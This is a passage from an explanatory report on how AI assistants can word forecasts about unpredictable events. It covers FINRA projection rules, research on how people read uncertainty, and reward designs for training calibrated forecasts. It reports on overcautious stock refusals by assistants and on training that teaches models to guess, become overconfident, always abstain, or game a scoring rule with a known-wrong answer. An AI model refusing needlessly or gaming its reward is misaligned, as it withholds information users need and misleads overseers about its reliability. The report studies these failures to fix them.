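US stockbrokers face the same question, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, restricts the forecasts they can give. According to the *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, FINRA's Rule 2210 prohibits a firm's communications from implying that past performance will recur, and they may not "predict or project performance". The ban is meant to protect investors who may not understand the limits of a projection. It has exceptions, and in October 2026 the SEC approved another, which takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to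 FINRA's *Notices*.

| Exception | What a firm may give | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical illustration | The result of assumed returns, as in a savings calculator | It doesn't predict how likely the assumptions or the result are |
| Investment analysis tool | The likelihood of various investment outcomes | The tool meets a separate rule, Rule 2214 |
| Research report | A price target for a stock or bond | The report has a reasonable basis for it and explains the method and risks |
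| New exception, from February 2027 | A projected or targeted return for a security, portfolio or strategy | The firm has policies to match it to a suitable audience, explains its assumptions and limits, and records its source |

Separate rules also allow projected figures for options and security futures, provided the firm doesn't suggest that they are certain.

FINRA has therefore never treated all numbers about the future alike. The savings calculator gives a conditional figure, and the analysis tool gives something like a forecast distribution. The research report comes closest to a bare point forecast, but it must include the reasoning behind the number.

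The new exception came after almost ten years of argument. FINRA first floated the idea in 2017, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). SEC staff approved a version for sophisticated investors in July 2024, but the commission suspended that approval within days. FINRA filed a broader proposal in February 2026, then dropped an explicit requirement that projections have a reasonable basis. In its *Response to Comments* (2026), FINRA argues that the requirement is unnecessary because its general standards already ban exaggerated or misleading forecasts.

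Critics wanted more protection for ordinary investors. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued that people rely more heavily on projections, even though these are often "incredibly uncertain and complex". State regulators asked that retail investors receive projections only with a recommendation to buy or sell, as Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports. FINRA refused, because a firm's general duties already protect retail customers. But it said firms generally still can't send projections to a mass retail audience, because they can't form any expectation about that audience's finances or goals.

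The rule covers brokers, and FINRA reminded them in 2024 that its rules still apply when they use generative AI. It doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant whose developer isn't a member firm. It is also an imperfect model for such an assistant, because brokers earn money when an attractive projection persuades someone to trade, and this incentive to exaggerate is weaker for an assistant that sells no investments. FINRA's concern about mass audiences applies more directly. Popular assistants have hundreds of millions of users and usually have little information about their finances, although an assistant, unlike an advertisement, can ask users about them.

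### What AI developers have decided

According to an episode of the SSC Podcast (2023), GPT-4 in April 2023 would probably have answered a forecasting question with "boring boilerplate" about how the future is uncertain and speculating is irresponsible. Assistants often gave such stock refusals then, but developers' published rules now provide little support for these refusals.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, alongside "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". An advisor that simply refuses to discuss the wedding weather does not provide that information.

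The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also rank possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking suits questions that have an answer now. For a forecast, it is a good reason not to say "it will stay dry" when that is likely to be wrong. It doesn't justify withholding a 30% chance of rain, because that estimate isn't a wrong answer if it rains.

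Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks the company's models to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. It also discourages deliberate vagueness and treats needless refusals and caveats as having real downsides, not as a safe default. One reason it gives is that as AIs become more capable and influential, "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

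An assistant could follow these general principles by giving a single probability, a range or a labelled baseline. But the principles count against both a confident point forecast and an empty refusal.

### Where the views still part

For most questions, the disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. A Bayesian, a follower of Knight and a robust planner could all accept the answer "It rains there on about three in ten such dates, so book somewhere with a roof." Two kinds of question are harder.

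Some events have no good comparison class. Suppose someone asks whether there would be a war if one country began, alone, to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has done this on a large scale. A forecaster could look at disputes over shared rivers or nuclear fallout, but it is unclear whether either is similar enough to be useful. Giving each possible outcome an equal chance doesn't help, because the result depends on how the forecaster divides the outcomes. If they are war and no war, the chance of war is 50%. If the forecaster splits "no war" into "agreement" and "stalemate", it falls to 33%.

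A Bayesian would still give a number here and point out that governments have to decide how to respond. Knight's followers would say that the number only describes the forecaster's state of mind. Both can be right, and an assistant asked for a probability can give one if it says that the number is a judgement with no track record to support it and explains what would change it. If its honest range runs from 1% to 60%, it will help more by explaining how such a war could start and which precautions are worth taking anyway.

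The other hard case is a user who will ignore the range. The reply to the second premise was that a label cancels the false implication, but it does so only if the user takes it in. A clear label will satisfy someone who thinks honesty depends only on what the speaker says, but not someone who thinks it also depends on what the speaker can expect the listener to believe. The latter may prefer to withhold the number, much as FINRA does with mass audiences. The choice depends partly on how people read forecasts and partly on what they do after a refusal. Refusing to give an investor a number doesn't protect them if they go to a confident tipster instead.

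If an assistant expects the user to remember only one figure, it can at least choose the one most useful for the user's decision. For the investor saving for a deposit, that figure is 92, because planning on 102 would leave them short about half the time.

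## How to word an answer about something unpredictable

Labelling a number as a baseline forecast helps only if the reader understands the label. Psychologists have tested how people read ranges, percentages and words such as "likely", and more recently how they react to expressions of uncertainty in an AI system's answers. Most of these experiments used questions that already had an answer, so applying their results to forecasts takes some judgement.

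### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words official meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

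| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without a number beside it | Median reading with a number beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the phrases appeared without numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A table of the official meanings helped only a little. If an assistant tells a family that war is "very unlikely", meaning a 4% chance, they may think it means one chance in three.

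The problem also occurs in other languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the gap. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% at the IPCC but 60–90% at NATO.

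Many organisations still prefer to describe probabilities in words because they worry that numbers look too precise. Giving a numerical range beside the word deals with much of that worry.

They may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

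The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could be chance, but in the first four experiments combined, ranges reduced trust slightly and sentences like this reduced it much more. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, who noticed the uncertainty in a range but trusted the number no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

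It is reasonable for people to trust a number less when they learn that it is uncertain. But if they are told only that the true value could be "somewhat higher or lower", they can't tell how much less to trust it.

Other results show that adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't make readers see it as more uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, so an assistant should explain what a wide range means for the user's decision.

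In 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night the players saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. People who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice alone ("salt the roads") didn't improve decisions, but advice combined with the probability gave the best results. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests that the extra trust may arise because a forecast seems more correct if the weather falls within the range it predicted.

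### Numbers that people misread

People can also misunderstand numbers. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Many thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. New York was the only city where most people chose the intended meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. An assistant can avoid this confusion by saying what it is counting, as in "Some rain fell there on about 3 in 10 dates like yours."

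People make a different mistake with hurricane maps. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the likely path of a storm's centre. Forecasters traditionally base its width on past errors, so that the centre stays inside about two times in three. Wind and flooding often reach well outside the cone, but some people mistakenly think it shows the area in danger, or that the storm will grow as the cone widens. In 2004, many Floridians focused on the line down the middle of Hurricane Charley's cone, which pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore much further south, still inside the cone. The investor could make similar mistakes with a range for the index, by looking only at its middle or by treating its ends as limits.

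People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people answered "50" less often when they had a scale from 0 to 100% in front of them. If an assistant says 50%, a listener may think it has no idea. When it does estimate 50%, it should give the basis, such as "the index has risen in about half of such weeks", and it should avoid the figure when it has no estimate.

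### How people react when an AI expresses doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "There is uncertainty, but".

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
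|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no doubt | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| Some with "I'm not sure" | 75% | 73% | 48% |
| Some with "There is uncertainty" | 78% | 68% | 40% |
| No AI answers | – | 74% | 65% |

When an AI said "I'm not sure", people were clearly less likely to accept its wrong answers. "There is uncertainty" had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI still did better than those who saw either phrase. The AI in the study expressed doubt at random, so an assistant that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong might help more.

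A blanket expression of doubt can also lead people to ignore good information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% with "It's most likely". The listed percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 84% is large. If an assistant puts "I'm not sure" in front of a well-founded 30% chance of rain on a particular afternoon, people may disregard the 30%. The assistant should state the 30% without hedging and say it is unsure whether that afternoon will be wet.

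*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read the models' usual explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities favoured the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

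Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence ("I am somewhat sure" for medium confidence, for instance). People estimated the AI's accuracy better in these cases, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An assistant that admits doubt should therefore also tell people where to look or what to do.

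In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with an AI more when it marked its uncertainty word by word, but they were no better at spotting errors. When the AI used a coarser marking, of the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. People can thus rely on detailed signals of doubt instead of checking the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly, so an assistant should not cite a weather site for the wedding date unless the site has useful information about it.

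### "Nobody can know" and "I don't know"

The wording also affects where people think the doubt comes from. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 21% of people who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "There is uncertainty". People who saw the second phrase more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information, and were more willing to use the system again.

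Developers may therefore be tempted to have an assistant say that something is unpredictable when the assistant just doesn't know the answer. That would harm a user who could get a good answer elsewhere. The opposite mistake is harmful too. If an assistant says only "I don't know" about the weather in six weeks, the couple may go looking for someone who claims to know.

| Who could answer now? | What the assistant can say |
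|---|---|
| Nobody | "Nobody can forecast rain for that afternoon yet." |
| Someone with better information | "I can't see tonight's forecast, but the weather service will have one." |
| The assistant can't tell | "I don't know of a reliable forecast for this, but a specialist might." |

An answer about the border clash needs more careful wording, because the two governments may know things that nobody else does. The advisor can accurately say "Public information doesn't show what the governments have decided," but "Nobody can know" would be too strong.

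### False reassurance in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months before a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people on 6 April 2009. Shortly before the large earthquake, a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents with predictions based on radon gas, including a false alarm for the nearby town of Sulmona. Italy's Major Risks Commission met on 31 March and concluded that a major earthquake was improbable but could not be excluded.

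Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, gave the public a more comforting message. In an interview recorded before the meeting, he said that the tremors were releasing energy and so made a larger earthquake less likely. Most experts say this was false, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Prosecutors argued that because of such reassurance, some residents stayed inside that night when they would normally have left their homes after a small tremor.

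In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution accused them of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public. Some reports wrongly claimed that they were accused of failing to predict the earthquake.

An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It convicted De Bernardinis on 13 counts, cleared him on 16 others and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter* reports that the judges found a proven link between an expert's words and the victims' actions only in his case. In November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

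Giuliani and De Bernardinis both claimed to know something they didn't. The false alarm frightened people, but false reassurance can persuade people to give up a precaution that would have saved them. An honest answer that week would have been, "A large earthquake is unlikely, but the tremors make it more likely than usual, and nobody can say when one might come. If you normally go outside after a tremor, keep doing so."

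### What a good answer contains

An answer about something unpredictable should usually cover five points:

1. **What can't be known, and why.** Budescu and colleagues recommend naming the source of the uncertainty and saying whether more research could reduce it.
2. **The baseline forecast**, adjusted for any good evidence, with a clear definition of the event.
3. **What would change the estimate.**
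4. **When to ask again**, or whether waiting will help at all.
5. **What to do meanwhile.** The road-salting experiments suggest that advice works best alongside a probability.

Each point needs only a sentence or so, since a longer answer may sound more reliable than it is. The examples below reuse the invented figures for the wedding and the border clash.

**The wedding.** A poor answer would be: "I can't predict the weather that far ahead. Many factors could affect it, so please check a reliable forecast closer to the date." A good answer would be:

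> Nobody can forecast that afternoon yet, because small errors in today's weather data grow too much over six weeks. In past years, some rain fell there on about 3 in 10 days around that date. A seasonal outlook might shift those odds slightly. The forecast will be worth checking about ten days before, and it will be more reliable in the last three days. If rain would cost you much more than a marquee, I'd reserve one now, ideally one you can cancel.

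Everything in the poor answer is true, but the couple can't use it to decide about the marquee. "I can't" also suggests that another service might do better, and "closer to the date" could mean a day or a month before the wedding. The good answer gives them the odds and a time to check again.

**The stock index.** A poor answer would be: "With strong earnings and interest rates likely to fall, the index should reach about 5,200 in 90 days, although markets are always uncertain." A good answer would be:

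> Nobody can reliably say whether the index will be higher or lower in 90 days, because today's price already reflects what traders expect. The index is at 5,000 now and has about an 80% chance of ending between 4,600 and 5,600. A crash could take it much lower. I'd widen that range if the market became more volatile, but asking again next week won't make the direction clearer. If you'll need this money in 90 days, you could keep it in savings.

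The poor answer gives reasons that other traders already know, which make the forecast of 5,200 sound more reliable than it is. The investor can't tell from "Markets are always uncertain" whether to expect an error of 50 points or 500. The good answer indicates how large an error to expect and discourages the investor from waiting for a clearer signal.

**The border clash.** A poor answer would be: "Clashes like this usually calm down, and neither side wants a war. Your family should be fine." A good answer, after one government has called up its reserves, would be:

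> Public information doesn't show what the two governments will do. I'd put the chance of a war, meaning at least 1,000 battle deaths within three months, at about 17%, or one in six. My estimate ranges from 5% to 36%, depending on which past clashes I compare this one with. An embassy evacuation could raise it, and a lasting ceasefire would lower it. It's worth asking me again if either happens, or in a week. Your family should pack their documents, fill the car and agree on where to go, because even a smaller clash could reach them. If the authorities tell them to leave, they should go.

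The first part of the poor answer is true, since most clashes don't become wars. But the assistant can't know what both sides want, and "should be fine" resembles the reassurance in L'Aquila because it could persuade the family not to prepare. The good answer also avoids raising a false alarm. It recommends precautions that would be only a small burden if nothing happens, and "one in six" makes clear that war is not the likely outcome.

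### When the user insists on one number

Suppose the investor replies, "I don't want a range. Just give me one number." The assistant can agree, and match the number to the investor's purpose:

> The middle of the range is 5,100. The index is about as likely to end above that as below it, and could easily end 300 points away from it. If you're counting on this money for a house deposit, 4,600 is a safer figure to plan around, because there's only about a one-in-ten chance that the index will end lower.

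If the investor still wants something shorter, the assistant could say "5,100, probably between 4,600 and 5,600". "About 5,100" would be worse, because van der Bles and colleagues found that words like "around" and "estimated" don't make people see a figure as uncertain. If the number has to go into a spreadsheet cell, the assistant can enter 5,100 and label the column "middle estimate, 80% range 4,600–5,600".

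The couple might similarly insist on a yes or no. "Probably dry, but with a 30% chance of rain" answers them directly and keeps the figure they need. If they ask the assistant to drop the 30%, it can say "More likely dry than wet, but I'd still book the marquee". That gives them a short answer without leading them to skip a sensible precaution.

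## How training can reward honest forecasts

An assistant is unlikely to give answers like these unless its training rewards them. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a formula or a person scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring method strongly affects whether the assistant guesses, refuses or states a probability.

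### The incentive to guess

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best reply under this grading. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

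"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth can give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for an answer containing invented facts. Training a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

A grader that accepts only a yes or a no gives no credit for "there's a 30% chance of rain". It favours "it will stay dry" whenever rain is the less likely outcome.

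### Paying for "I don't know"

A simple fix is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p for answering and c for abstaining, so answering is better only when p is greater than c.

Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Multiplying all three scores by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1, t and 0, which is the first scheme with c = t. Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the threshold t, because otherwise the model has no information about how confident it should be before answering.

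This works well for questions like Kalai's birthday, but not for forecasts. The table shows the best reply under three values of c.

| What the assistant believes | c = 0 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index has a 55% chance of rising | "It will rise" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| The wedding has a 70% chance of staying dry | "It will stay dry" | "It will stay dry" | "I don't know" |
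| The clash has an 83% chance of not becoming a war | "There will be no war" | "There will be no war" | "I don't know" |

The assistant doesn't state the probability at any value of c. When c is 0.6, it withholds the 55% from the investor and falsely reassures the family near the border. When c is 0.9, it stops reassuring the family but doesn't tell them about the 17% chance of war, which they need to know to decide whether to pack.

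### Why the Brier score rewards stating 55%

A better reward scores the probability itself. Suppose an assistant believes that an event has probability p and states q. If the event happens, its Brier penalty is (1 − q)², and if not, the penalty is q². On average it expects:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The assistant can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the assistant does best by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 55%, its expected penalty is 0.2475 for saying 55%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.45 for saying 100%.

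The logarithmic score also gives the assistant its highest expected reward when it reports the probabilities it believes, and it extends easily to ranges and full distributions. For a yes-or-no event, the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to what happened. For an index, the developer can fix several bands in advance and reward the logarithm of the probability given to the band where the index ends. The assistant shouldn't choose the band, because it could then earn a nearly perfect score by giving a 99.9% probability that the index will end between 0 and a million.

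For a full curve, the reward is the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. If the curve is a bell with centre m and standard deviation s, and the outcome is x, this is:

reward = −ln s − (x − m)²/(2s²) − 0.92

The first term penalises wide curves, and the second penalises distant outcomes, especially when the curve is narrow. Take an index now at 100, with forecasts that all centre on 102:

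| Standard deviation | Reward if the index ends at 106 | Reward if it ends at 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (overconfident) | −3.6 | −14.1 |
| 8 (the 90-day estimate) | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| 30 (far too cautious) | −4.3 | −4.4 |

If a forecast has the right centre and states a standard deviation of s when the true one is σ, its average reward is −ln s − σ²/(2s²) plus a constant. This is highest when s equals σ.

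Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives a score of minus infinity if the event happens, so developers usually keep stated probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Some questions need an answer as well as a probability, such as who will win an election. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

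reward = correct − (q − correct)²

By the algebra above, an answer with probability p of being right, given with confidence q, has an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². The best confidence for any answer is p, which gives an expected reward of p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer given with zero confidence avoids the Brier penalty, but its expected reward is zero.

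The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. A model could therefore score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as that a dead politician will win the election, and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues used a small open model to compare RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

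| Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar tests, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, typically 21 points, but the original model's gap was 40 points, and right-or-wrong training had widened it. Telling the model trained that way to reason about its uncertainty helped only slightly, reducing its gap on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34.

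All these questions already had answers. To learn whether similar rewards improve forecasts, researchers have trained models on real events.

### Training on events that have happened

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.215 before training, and the average of seven of its forecasts scored 0.190 after training. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Training improved the model's forecasts, but not enough to replace the market price, which scored 0.151.

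Later experiments found larger gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a different model with the logarithmic score on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. The starting score was about what always answering 50% would get. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only reached 0.239, so the improvement didn't come from repeated sampling.

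*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters by comparing five on questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. Events happened 28.5% of the time in the test, so a forecaster who always forecast 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204.

| Training reward | Brier score | Skill over the overall frequency | Calibration error |
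|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.09 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.043 |
| A rule that mainly penalises errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.095 |

Training with the Brier or logarithmic score roughly doubled the model's skill. The small differences between those two may be luck, since the main comparison included only one model trained with each reward. The last rule did worse, although it also gives honest forecasts the highest expected score. One possible reason is that most of the events were unlikely, and this rule barely rewards distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance.

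In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to search for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates. Its Brier score, on the original scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771. Most of the improvement came from better use of evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, whereas the articles the trained model chose improved other models' forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.02.

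Even after training, the AlphaBet model forecast less accurately than the crowd. It typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did, based on its average logarithmic score.

These systems produce probabilities for set questions, but an assistant also has to explain its answer. Training a separate program to correct an existing model's probabilities may achieve some of the gain with less computing power. Damani and colleagues tried something similar on HotpotQA and got a calibration error of 0.07, not far behind RLCR's 0.03. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparing the two approaches on forecasting, using the same data and computing power for each.

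### How an algorithm can undo a good reward

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm changes the rewards. For example, a popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model answer each question several times and subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

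Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model gives two answers, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% answer has the better Brier score by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 90% answer is worse by 0.17. On average, the honest answer wins:

0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.17 = −0.01

With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The 90% answer wins 80% of the time, so it now earns 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6, on average. The training signal depends only on how often the overconfident answer is better, so a large loss counts no more than a small one.

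In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to forecast artificial events whose true probabilities they knew. With standard GRPO, the model assigned 99% to every event that was more likely than not and 1% to every other event, and its calibration error was 0.24. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error fell below 0.01. Both versions put their forecasts on the correct side of 50% in 75% of cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

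The same thing happens with real events. In Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket experiment, 39% of forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. Ye and colleagues found that the division also made forecasts worse on questions with more than two possible outcomes.

### Training a model to stop in time

Abstention is still useful when a wrong action would do more harm than no action. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training with the reward of 1, c and 0 is fragile. In one test, a small network had to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square. When c, the reward for retreating, was 0.4, the network soon retreated every time. The same happened at every other value they tried from 0.3 upwards, but at 0.1 the network almost stopped retreating.

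The collapse happens in two stages. Early in training, the model rarely succeeds, so retreating earns more than trying. The training therefore makes retreat more common. Then the training signal disappears. Let a be the probability that the model makes an attempt and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average reward is:

a × s + (1 − a) × c

Training adjusts a through an internal score, and the effect of a small change in that score is proportional to:

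a × (1 − a) × (s − c)

When a falls from 50% to 1%, the factor a × (1 − a) falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, so the training signal becomes about 25 times weaker. If the model answers a question eight times and says "I don't know" each time, all eight answers earn the same reward, c, and the algorithm has nothing to compare. The model also stops practising, so it never learns to answer questions that practice could have taught it to answer.

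Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(chance of avoiding an error)

The slope of ln x is 1/x, so when only 1% of attempts succeed, the logarithm multiplies the training signal from success by 100, which offsets the shrinkage. Training therefore still strongly encourages the model to try, as long as some of its sampled attempts succeed.

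Researchers trained one model to follow instructions that set one of five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model declined to answer at least 73% of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

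The model also showed this habit on a test that included unanswerable questions on subjects such as history and medicine. It abstained on the right questions more reliably when instructed to be cautious, and did better than a standard version of a similar model.

The researchers used mazes, mathematics problems and Minesweeper, none of which were forecasts. Practice can make abstention unnecessary on an AIME problem, because a better solver could find the answer, but it won't let a model reliably predict the direction of an index 90 days ahead. With c at 0.6, a model could learn to always decline that question, and the investor would still not hear about the 55% or the likely range.

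GracefulRL lets the developer choose what the model does when it doesn't attempt the task. For forecasts, the model could give a labelled baseline instead of saying "I don't know", but Arora and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why chaotic domains are harder to train on

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was good. If an index has a 55% chance of rising, a forecast of 55% beats a forecast of 50% by an average of only 0.0025 on the Brier score. On any one question, the 55% forecast scores 0.0475 better if the index rises and 0.0525 worse if it doesn't, which happens 45% of the time. The random variation in this difference is about 20 times the average advantage.

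The problem is worse when the algorithm compares several answers to the same question. Whether the index rises or falls, the answer that gave the actual outcome the highest probability scores best. Each question therefore pushes the model towards 0% or 100%, and these pushes balance out only over many similar questions. There may be too few such questions about wars. If 4% of clashes become wars, a training set of 25 clashes has a 36% chance of containing no wars, in which case the model would learn that the risk is zero.

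A developer could reward the model for matching a market price or a weather service's probability, which varies less than a single outcome. But the model would then learn to copy that source's mistakes too, and there may be no such source for the border clash.

Feedback is also slow, because a forecast about the next 90 days can't be rewarded until they have passed. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts, fills in the rewards once the events have happened and updates the model daily. This makes live training practical, but the fastest feedback comes from short-range questions, and training on those may do little to improve longer-range forecasts.

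Most researchers avoid the wait by using past events, where the answers can leak in several ways:

- The model may remember the event from its original training.
- A web page may carry an old date but contain later edits.
- The question may give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found the answer in over 40% of the questions that their software had generated from news articles and selected for use.
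- The choice of questions may give it away. If a question asks whether a war will start by December and it was settled in June, the answer must be yes.

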